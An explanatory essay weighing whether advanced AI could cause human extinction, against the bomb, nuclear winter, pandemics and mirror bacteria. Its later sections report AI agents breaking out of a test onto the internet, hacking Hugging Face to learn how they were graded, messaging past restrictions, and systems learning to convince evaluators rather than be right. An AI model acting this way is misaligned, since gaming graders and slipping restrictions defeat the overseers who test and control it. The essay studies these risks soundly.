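# Could advanced AI cause human extinction as no earlier technology could, and how fast should it be developed?

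## What exactly is being claimed?

Some researchers, company leaders and philosophers hold that sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human being, and that no earlier technology posed a comparable danger. Many of them conclude that companies and governments should develop AI more slowly, or should stop short of some level of capability. Their critics think that extinction is very hard to bring about, that AI resembles earlier technologies that people learned to live with, or that delay would itself cause deaths by holding back medicine and wealth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, finds that some experts consider human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time.

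As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some famous open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of the research used to build their successors. Publicly available systems still fail at a lot of work that skilled people do routinely, so nobody has yet released a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly everything.

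### Where the idea came from

The worry is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people could switch it off, they would as a species "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, 2019). The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the worry the form it still has. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote his conclusion with a proviso that other writers often drop: the first such machine is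 the last invention people need ever make, if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good nonetheless wanted the machine built soon, and his abstract begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Nearly forty years later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, roughly in order of probability. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might all unknowingly be living. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* expanded that one paragraph into a full argument and brought it to general readers.

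The *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence which states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Signing the statement commits a person to little, because it gives no probability of extinction and doesn't address how fast AI should be developed. All three company heads went on building more capable systems. Other groups go much further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) states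 that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. People who agree that AI could cause extinction may therefore disagree about how likely it is and what should be done about it.

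### Extinction, global catastrophe, existential catastrophe

Human extinction means the death of every human being. Killing 99% of eight billion people would be by far the worst event in history, but it would leave 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany. A disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who can recover is a global catastrophe. The cutoff for that category is arbitrary. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population.

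The 80 million matter because whatever kills the other 99% may well not reach them. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a cause of extinction would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that the spread of a disaster, the failure of attempts to stop it and the failure of survivors to adapt each need a separate argument, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the next. A convincing account of how an AI could bring down power grids and food supplies on every continent would show how it could cause a global catastrophe, but extinction would require some further mechanism.

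Existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also any permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as lasting subjugation. If machines permanently took over every important decision, that could be an existential catastrophe even if people were numerous, healthy and rich. Arguments and probabilities about "existential risk" therefore need adjusting before they are applied to extinction. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues carefully, step by step, that AI could permanently disempower humanity. He sees "a disturbingly substantive chance" that many people now alive, himself included, will live to see this, so the outcome he describes is not necessarily extinction.

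Bostrom originally defined an existential risk as one that threatens the survival of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or a drastic and lasting loss of what that life could become. A superintelligence that killed every human might itself count as intelligent life from Earth. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes human extinction an existential catastrophe only if whatever comes after it is worth little. Sienicki and Sienicki handle this by explicitly assuming that human extinction would also end humanity's prospects. The loophole makes little difference to most people when the question is how fast to develop AI, because they would object to dying regardless of what replaced humanity.

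### The machine, and what could go wrong with it

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The range of tasks matters as much as the size of its lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute recounts that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and within three days played it better than any person. It posed no threat because it could only play Go. A superintelligence would have a comparable lead in science, engineering, persuasion and military planning at the same time.

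Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a location rather than to collect the coin, and the two goals produced identical behaviour as long as the coin stayed put. In another experiment, researchers rewarded AI systems for answers that human evaluators approved of, and the systems became better at convincing the evaluators without becoming more often right. Neither case involved malice. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that an AI can do great harm without hostility if it competently pursues the wrong thing, contrary to the popular picture of a machine that comes to hate its creators.

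Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. Loss of control and misalignment can each occur without the other. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned, but its trainers could switch it off at any time. A system could also escape supervision because someone deliberately instructed it to, and so be doing what that person intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for losing control of an AI: it is able to undermine oversight, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

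Recursive self-improvement is the modern version of Good's loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It matters to the argument because, if each generation speeds up the arrival of the next, the time between a system that people can supervise and one that they cannot might be short. People would then have less chance to learn from small failures before a large one. How fast such a loop would run is an open question, and a slow one would considerably weaken the case for alarm.

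### The argument in steps

With those terms in hand, the case for caution runs like this:

1. People can build a sufficiently advanced AI.
2. Such an AI could have the means to kill everyone.
3. There is a non-negligible chance that it would, through its own aims, through human misuse or through conflict.
4. No earlier technology combined these features.
5. The pace of development affects that chance.

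Therefore caution should outweigh the benefits of speed.

"Sufficiently advanced" is deliberately loose. An AI that ends humanity in pursuit of its own aims would probably have to be a superintelligence, or close to one. Misuse might require much less capability, so it could be a threat even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, separates scenarios of accident and misuse, such as an AI that helps someone create a novel and highly lethal pathogen, from scenarios in which AI systems adopt goals that go against human interests. The literature gives more attention to the second kind.

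The steps also depend on one another, so Carlsmith assesses each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives an 80% chance that AI of the relevant kind arrives this century, a 50% chance that it would then have the means to kill everyone, and a 10% chance that it would then do so. The product is 4%. A sceptic who puts any one of the three near zero will get a product near zero too. Someone who has doubts at every step may still end up with a figure that would be alarming in other settings, such as a 4% chance that a flight will crash.

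The word "non-negligible" in premise 3 also implies a view about how bad extinction would be, because whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is negligible depends on what the outcome is.

### The missing premise

Nothing in premises 1 to 5 is about what anybody ought to do. Defenders of the conclusion therefore have to add the value judgement that reducing the chance of extinction is worth more than whatever people lose by going slower. Reasonable people can reject that judgement, and some already reject one of the premises.

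A person can accept premises 1 to 4 and still doubt that pace matters. They might think the danger is the same whenever the machine arrives, or that a delay in one country would let a more careless developer elsewhere take the lead. Another person can grant that slower development is safer and still think it would sacrifice too much. Good foresaw both the intelligence explosion and the problem of controlling the machine, but he wanted it built early because he believed humanity's survival depended on it.

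Values alone can change the answer greatly, as another invented example shows. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%. In expectation, that would save 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. If the delay also kept life-saving medicine from more than 80 million people, it would do more harm than good on a simple count of lives. This calculation reflects the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose.

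On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, whoever they turn out to be. *A simple argument for the badness of human extinction* quotes an estimate by Carl Sagan and Richard Turco that about a quadrillion people will have lived in all if humanity lasts another 10 million years or so, as a successful species typically does, and its population does not grow much. One percentage point of extinction risk then amounts to ten trillion lives, far more than any medical benefit to the present population could save. Two people who agree on every estimate about AI can therefore give opposite advice if only one of them counts future people.

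How much it matters whether the last 80 million people survive depends on the same disagreement. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also prevent everything that might have come afterwards. He expected most people to disagree.

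### What "no earlier technology" could mean

Premise 4 answers the objection that people developed every earlier technology about as fast as they could and are still here. The case for caution doesn't strictly need this premise, since a 4% chance of extinction from AI would be reason for alarm even if nuclear weapons had once carried the same chance. But the objection is a natural one, and how well premise 4 answers it depends on which of three things the premise means.

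The claim may mean that AI is more likely to cause extinction than any earlier technology was. This comparison of probabilities can be no more reliable than the estimates behind it. The claim could be true even if AI caused extinction by familiar means, such as giving many more people access to a known kind of weapon.

The claim may be that AI would kill by a different mechanism. A nuclear warhead stays in its silo until someone launches it, and it can't resist being dismantled. A capable AI could make plans, change them when people tried to stop it, and help invent the next dangerous technology. Sienicki and Sienicki attribute the difference to the combination of such properties, none of which is decisive alone. But a mechanism can be entirely new and also very unlikely to cause extinction, so its novelty is little guide to the odds.

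Or it may mean that the outcome would be more complete. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, largely through famine, which would leave about three billion alive. An AI that was still acting after the first disaster might hunt down the survivors, which smoke from a nuclear war can't do, or it might keep altering the Earth's environment for its own purposes, regardless of who could live in it. Of the three meanings, this one bears most directly on extinction because it offers a reason why the last 80 million would die as well, but it also requires the AI to do the most.

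Even the word "could" is ambiguous. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have caused human extinction. Physicists have since established that this was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to decide with the knowledge they have. If "could" refers to what the laws of nature allow, the test could not have caused extinction, and AI may turn out to be unable to cause it either. If it refers to what informed people were unable to rule out, AI has at least one predecessor, and the proper comparison is with the bomb as it looked before anyone had set one off.

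## Could any earlier technology have wiped out humanity?

### Setting fire to the air

The physicists who designed the atomic bomb had reason to fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. An atomic explosion is hot enough to make light nuclei fuse, and fusion releases more heat. Air is mostly nitrogen, so if nitrogen nuclei near the bomb fused and heated their neighbours enough to fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, worried about this for a time, but by the summer of 1945 the idea had become a joke. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the first test would end all life on Earth. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, recalled in 1991 that physicists already knew such a reaction was impossible. Even so,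 when James Conant, another of the project's leaders, saw the flash of the test, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had ignited.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a secret report in August 1946. A reaction spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The three deliberately overestimated the gains by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch and that all the energy released heats the air. The loss they counted was the radiation that fast electrons emit as they pass nuclei, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around a hundred billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, and only a bomb far larger than any then under consideration could have heated the air that much. In a very large mass of hot air,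 the electrons would also lose energy to passing light, which would widen the margin further.

The report is less confident at its end than at its beginning. It concludes that some more complicated kind of burning can't be excluded, and it recommends further work because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react. Teller had already told Fermi in 1945 that the first test carried more risk than later ones would, because it required extrapolating further from known facts. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that a runaway reaction in the oceans would require twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain. It would also take a bomb of 20 million megatons to start the reaction, while the largest bomb ever tested yielded about 50 megatons.

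### Particle colliders, and arguments that may be wrong

Similar fears arose when physicists built machines to smash atomic nuclei together at very high energies. Some people worried that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a kind of matter that converted everything it touched into more of itself. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York published a safety review of its collider in 1999, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, later did the same for the Large Hadron Collider. Both reviews relied heavily on evidence from cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth and the Moon at comparable or higher energies for billions of years without destroying either.

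The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions does not by itself show that colliders are safe. The debris of a cosmic-ray collision flies off at close to the speed of light, whereas a collider smashes two beams together head-on and might leave something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. CERN's reviewers therefore pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast debris and still exist. The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom proposed a solution to this problem in 2005. If planet-destroying disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

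In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a problem that applies to any such review. A review that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion is giving the chance on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose one safety argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster when the argument is flawed is one in ten thousand. The chance of a disaster that involves a flawed argument is then one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the review. These numbers are invented, but physicists do make this kind of mistake. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, expected about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had treated one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb as inert.

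Once the stated risk falls below the rate at which careful people make errors, an even lower figure is hardly more reassuring. This is no reason to think that colliders are dangerous, and both machines went on to run for years. The 1945 test was a bigger gamble than the colliders because its safety argument depended on a reaction rate that the physicists had to assume, and they had no natural experiment like the cosmic rays to support it.

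### Nuclear war

Nobody disputes that nuclear weapons could also kill through blast and fallout. In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, Ladish estimates the reach of both, using assumptions that favour extinction. He supposes that 14,000 warheads explode, each with a yield of one megaton (probably about ten times the true average), and that everyone in the 155 square kilometres around each explosion dies. Those areas total about 2.2 million square kilometres, or roughly 1.5% of the Earth's land. If every warhead exploded at ground level and the fallout patterns never overlapped, dangerous radiation could cover 112 million square kilometres, about three quarters of all land. In practice the wind would leave gaps, and attackers prefer to explode weapons high above cities, which produces little local fallout. Radiation from fallout also drops to survivable levels within weeks,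 and people could shelter until then under a few boards and a metre of earth. Arsenals have also shrunk, to about 9,600 deployable warheads in June 2025 according to Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*.

Hunger is the more serious threat. Burning cities produce soot, and if the soot rises above the weather, rain can't wash it out. Sunlight then warms it and lifts it higher, and it spreads around the globe and shades the ground for years, an effect called nuclear winter. The estimate of more than five billion deaths that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites comes from a 2022 study of this process by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues.

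Xia's team compared six amounts of soot, from 5 million tonnes after a war between India and Pakistan to 150 million tonnes after one between the United States, its allies and Russia. They used the resulting changes in temperature, rain and sunlight in models of four major crops and ocean fisheries, then added up the calories left in each country once stored food had run out. They assumed that international food trade would stop and that each country would give as many people as possible a bare survival ration of 1,911 calories a day. They counted everyone else as dead by the end of the second year.

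| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads and yield | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 × 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 | 500 × 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 × 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, calories from crops fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The 5.3 billion deaths are about 80% of the model's population, which was 6.7 billion because the food data were for 2010. If the same share of people died today, roughly 1.6 billion would be left alive, fewer than if 5.3 billion of today's eight billion died. The number of deaths depends heavily on what people do. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared equally across the world, but none of this is likely after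 a nuclear war.

Scientists disagree about whether the soot would rise that high. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, modelled the fires from a war between India and Pakistan. Their simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, close to the 5 million in earlier work, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removes it. When they instead assumed that 5 million tonnes reached the upper part of the weather layer, they found much the same cooling as the earlier work. The dispute is therefore mainly about the fires rather than how the climate would respond to the soot. Alan Robock, the Rutgers climatologist whose group had done much of the earlier work, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had used too little fuel and too much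 wind, had left out the heat that clouds release as they form, and had stopped the simulation too soon. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos scientists tested more fuel loads, defended their wind speed and conceded that the cloud effect needed more work.

The climate effect of a nuclear war depends heavily on how much fuel burns. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), simulated fires that burned 10 kilograms of material per square metre had no effect on the average global climate, while a hundred simultaneous fires burning 160 kilograms per square metre sent soot into the stratosphere. Even then, the disturbance lasted about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. *COMBUST* (Uhl, Cook and colleagues, 2025), a map of everything burnable in American buildings and cars, found about 21 tonnes per person, where the older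 soot studies had assumed 11. That somewhat favours Robock's side. But at 21 tonnes per person, a district would need nearly 8,000 residents per square kilometre to supply 160 kilograms per square metre, even if everything burned, and most American suburbs are far less densely populated. The map also doesn't show how high the smoke would rise.

Congress requested an independent assessment, but the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not conclude which side was right. The committee did no modelling of its own. It judged the uncertainty to be greatest for the fires and their smoke and for how societies would react, and it noted that many earlier studies assumed far larger wars than present stockpiles allow. Its own largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) observes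 that university scientists have generally found severe cooling while weapons-laboratory scientists have generally doubted it, and suspects the laboratories of protecting their mission. That suspicion is a reason to read the laboratories' papers carefully, but it isn't evidence about where the smoke would go. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

Most analysts expect survivors even if Robock's group is right, so the dispute has limited bearing on the question of extinction. After 150 million tonnes of soot, northern summers would be 10 to 30 degrees colder, but the equator only about 5. In Xia's model, Australia still has enough food because its wheat does well in cooler weather. The researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson picked out Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands as the island countries best able to feed themselves after a catastrophe that blocks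 sunlight. They expected "pockets of survivors around the planet in even the most severe" case, as The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023) reports. These countries would still face problems such as refugees and shortages of imported fuel and medicine. But the soot would clear after about a decade, and a few thousand people might be enough to rebuild a population.

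Ladish puts the chance that a full-scale war would cause extinction at under 1%. He quotes Luke Oman, a co-author of Robock's, who estimated the chance at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for the 150-million-tonne case. Oman based his estimate on the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which may have cooled the Earth by a similar amount and which our ancestors survived. He acknowledged that his estimate would be too low if Toba had cooled the Earth less than he assumed and still nearly wiped them out. More recent evidence, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, suggests that humans did not come that close to extinction.

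One dissenter, Steven Starr, compares nuclear winter to the event that killed the dinosaurs. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, he doubts that the last survivors could live among the chemical and radioactive waste of ruined countries. But he calls the question of extinction debatable and offers no mechanism that would reach people in places the war never touched. Ozone loss could affect people in such places. Xu and colleagues describe simulations in which a large war destroys up to three quarters of the world's ozone, and ultraviolet light in the tropics later reaches more than three times the level that counts as extreme. They nevertheless conclude that skin cancer would be a minor cause of death, and they estimate up to 75,000 extra deaths in the century after a regional war. The effect on crops and wild plants is unknown and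 is probably the larger worry.

### Engineered diseases and mirror bacteria

A disease could cause extinction more easily than a bomb in one respect, because it spreads by itself, but the historical record is reassuring. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. In the worst known case, diseases that European colonists carried to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, by one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, but the rest survived. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could by itself cause human extinction.

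The hardest part of wiping out humanity with a disease would be killing the last few per cent of people. A disease that passes from person to person spreads only while infected people meet others. Someone who falls gravely ill soon after infection meets few people, and each case leads to fewer new ones as deaths mount and frightened people keep apart. Some people will be resistant and others will be out of reach. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions would cope best with global catastrophes, notes that large islands can close their borders and that their remoteness helps keep a threat out.

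A deliberate attack could weaken some of these limits, because an engineer isn't bound to the combinations of traits that evolution favours, and an attacker could release a pathogen in many places at once. Few groups would want to kill everyone. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, hoped to kill everyone except its few thousand members. It tried to make an anthrax weapon and carried out attacks with nerve agents, but those attacks were local. Researchers disagree widely about the danger. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, while Ord put the chance as high as 1 in 30 this century. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks disease would most plausibly cause extinction in combination with other causes.

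Mirror bacteria would be a different sort of threat. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same form for the same job. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, and many of the microbes and viruses that prey on bacteria, recognise their targets largely by molecular shape, so they might not respond to it. In 2024 a group of leading biologists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They argued that such organisms would probably infect people, animals and plants, and they wrote of a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale".

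If they are right, most of the reasons to expect survivors of a pandemic would no longer hold. An organism that can live in soil and water does not need to spread from person to person, so it would not die out as people became scarce. Closing a port might only delay its arrival, and people in hiding would still depend on crops that it could attack.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the case against making one rests on arguments from immunology and ecology that may contain errors, as the arguments about colliders may. The danger could be smaller or greater than the biologists think, and a release might be impossible to reverse. They judged that the benefits of the research didn't justify the risk. They gave this advice while the work was still far from success and before any company or army depended on it, whereas the physicists of 1945 checked their calculation in the middle of a war,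 when the bomb was nearly ready.

### Climate change and geoengineering

Few researchers expect climate change to kill everyone directly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thinks it likely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees, which would cause enormous harm but leave large regions habitable. The worst cases are less well understood. In one model that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes, low clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches roughly three times today's level, adding a further 8 degrees of warming. The climate researcher Luke Kemp and his colleagues call such outcomes "dangerously unexplored". But nobody has yet shown how warming could cause human extinction, and the process would take decades or centuries, giving people time to move and adapt.

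Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to offset warming. The particles fall out within a year or two, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic ended the spraying after decades of use, the warming it had masked would return quickly. Humanity could then face two global catastrophes at once, though again these alone would not cause extinction.

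### What a long record of survival proves

Humans have survived volcanoes, asteroids and natural plagues throughout their history, and that record puts an upper bound on the risk of extinction from such causes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated this bound in 2019. If natural causes have a fixed chance μ of causing extinction each year, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − μ)^T, which is very close to e^(−μT) for small μ.

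*Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would be e^(−14.3), or less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the probability would be 10%, so a higher rate is unlikely, though not ruled out. The genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, goes back about two million years. The same 10% test over that period gives a ceiling of 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

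The ceiling holds only for dangers that were present throughout those years. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, points out that even natural dangers may have changed, because modern people depend on power grids and long supply chains that their ancestors lived without. The long record is no help in judging new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and over that period the 10% test rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35, a level that no serious analyst has proposed. The test can't be applied to a technology that nobody has built yet, because there is no record of surviving it.

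### How much of premise 4 is left

The claim that no earlier technology could cause human extinction is too strong if taken literally. Ladish allows that nuclear weapons built to spread long-lived radiation could in principle kill everyone. Such an arsenal would cost about as much as the largest now in existence and serve no military purpose, which is probably why no country has built one. The claim is therefore false if "could" includes what people knew how to make but chose not to. It is also false if "could" includes anything informed people cannot rule out, because they cannot rule out extinction from an ordinary nuclear war, though the odds are somewhere below one in a hundred.

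Physicists have good reasons to think that a nuclear explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere and that a collider could not have destroyed the Earth. Climate change and natural disease lack a mechanism for killing the last survivors. Mirror bacteria may have one, and they are the best evidence that AI is not the only technology that could cause human extinction. But they do not count as an earlier technology because, like superintelligence, they do not exist yet.

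The remaining claim is that no technology people have put to use has carried more than a small chance of killing everyone. For a full nuclear war, the chance is perhaps 1% and probably much less. This claim supports caution only if AI's chance is higher. AI might raise the chance of extinction partly through these older means. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have examined such scenarios, in which an AI uses nuclear weapons or pathogens against humanity.

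## What would make AI different from earlier dangerous technologies?

A full nuclear war would probably leave survivors, because the bombs stop falling and the soot eventually clears. People who consider AI more dangerous than nuclear war cite five features: it can plan, it can invent, people can copy it cheaply, its first serious failure might leave nobody to learn from it, and people can profit from building it. Critics have an answer to each. The fullest opposing case is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have since published an account of what they got wrong.

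### A threat that can change its plan

An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools, can try another approach when its first attempt fails, and a capable one could search for the people it had missed. A warhead can't do anything about the people it misses, and a virus can't detect that an island has closed its ports.

Agents did this on a small scale in 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other agents being tested exchanged messages through an old wiki site, despite restrictions on such contact, and attacked a public software repository to try to upload malicious code.

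Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, thinks alarm about such agents is misdirected. In the usual stories, an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon kills people, and AI only makes its use more likely. He argues that people who believe those stories should be at least as worried about public health and disarmament. He also points out that an AI trying to dominate humanity would need energy, spare parts and someone to pay for them, and that people could sabotage its supplies.

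The point about viruses and bombs is weaker than it looks, because containing one outbreak doesn't stop an attacker who studies the response and releases something else. The point about supplies is harder to answer. Chips fail and power stations need staff, so an AI that killed everyone before machines could make chips and operate power stations would soon stop running. An AI that planned well might wait until it no longer needed people, or it might have aims that didn't require its own survival. If it waited, extinction would depend on automated industry that nobody has yet built.

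### Weapons nobody has thought of

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects AI to go well beyond human scientists, whose brains evolved for purposes other than science and could grow only as large as the birth canal allowed. If it does, AI might find means of harm that nobody knows of today. A review of the known ways of killing everyone may find that most leave survivors, but it can't cover methods that haven't been discovered, just as a list made in 1900 could not have included the atomic bomb.

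Benthall replies that any weapon an AI could design must be physically possible, so people might have designed it eventually. AI may only bring the date forward, but that matters because defenders could use the extra time, perhaps a century, to develop vaccines and detectors. He suspects people's real fear is that an AI will achieve something humans otherwise never could.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to the argument that an uncontrolled agent would be catastrophic because the list of things it might do is endless. They would identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each one. Those defences would be worth having whoever the attacker was. They can't cover a danger that nobody has identified, but nobody can offer direct evidence for such a danger either. The possibility of new weapons is therefore a reason to be less confident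 in any estimate of the risk, including a low one, but it doesn't show how high the estimate should be.

### Cheap copies

It takes decades to raise and train a weapons scientist, but once a company has trained an AI system, running a second copy requires only more chips and electricity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can redesign a system while it is in use. The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters who expect very fast progress. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group argues that even if AI never surpassed the brightest humans, people would still face minds of that quality that worked many times faster and were "mass-produceable at will".

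Copies of an AI can divide up a task and share what they learn, while copies of a virus all do the same thing. The agents on the wiki site were already doing a little of this. Copying alone doesn't set AI apart, because a pathogen copies itself with fewer resources than any program and doesn't need a data centre whose owner can cut the power. Identical copies of an AI may also have identical weaknesses, so a method that catches one might catch them all.

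### Learning by trial and error

Aviation became safe largely because investigators found what had failed in crashes, and manufacturers and airlines then changed their designs and training. Nuclear power improved in a similar way after its accidents. This method works because even a terrible accident leaves nearly everyone alive to learn from it. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the design. The AI Futures Project fears a world in which people get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

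Narayanan and Kapoor think this leaves out the smaller failures that would come first. Before anyone trusted a system with important decisions, it would have to prove itself on unimportant ones, and a system that misread its instructions would fail at those. The AI Futures Project answers that companies do not always insist on these earlier tests, and gives the example of Grok, a chatbot built into a major social network. In 2025 its developers released an untested update, and for hours Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse. They withdrew it briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

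The incidents of 2026 are better evidence, and they partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis, which predicts that dangerous behaviour will show up early and in weak forms. OpenAI's agents did misbehave while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from able to cause serious harm. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries into the incidents by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of four individual states. They also warn that talk of "rogue" agents distracts investigators from the managers who decided how the agents would be tested. If investigators misdiagnose the failures in this way, they will learn the wrong lesson from them.

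People also have to see a failure before they can learn from it. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies locked their systems down quickly after the summer's incidents, but that the companies' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do. Unlike an aircraft, which doesn't conceal its metal fatigue, an AI might well get better at concealing what it is doing as it becomes more capable. Catching clumsy agents is useful practice, but it may not prepare people to catch skilful ones.

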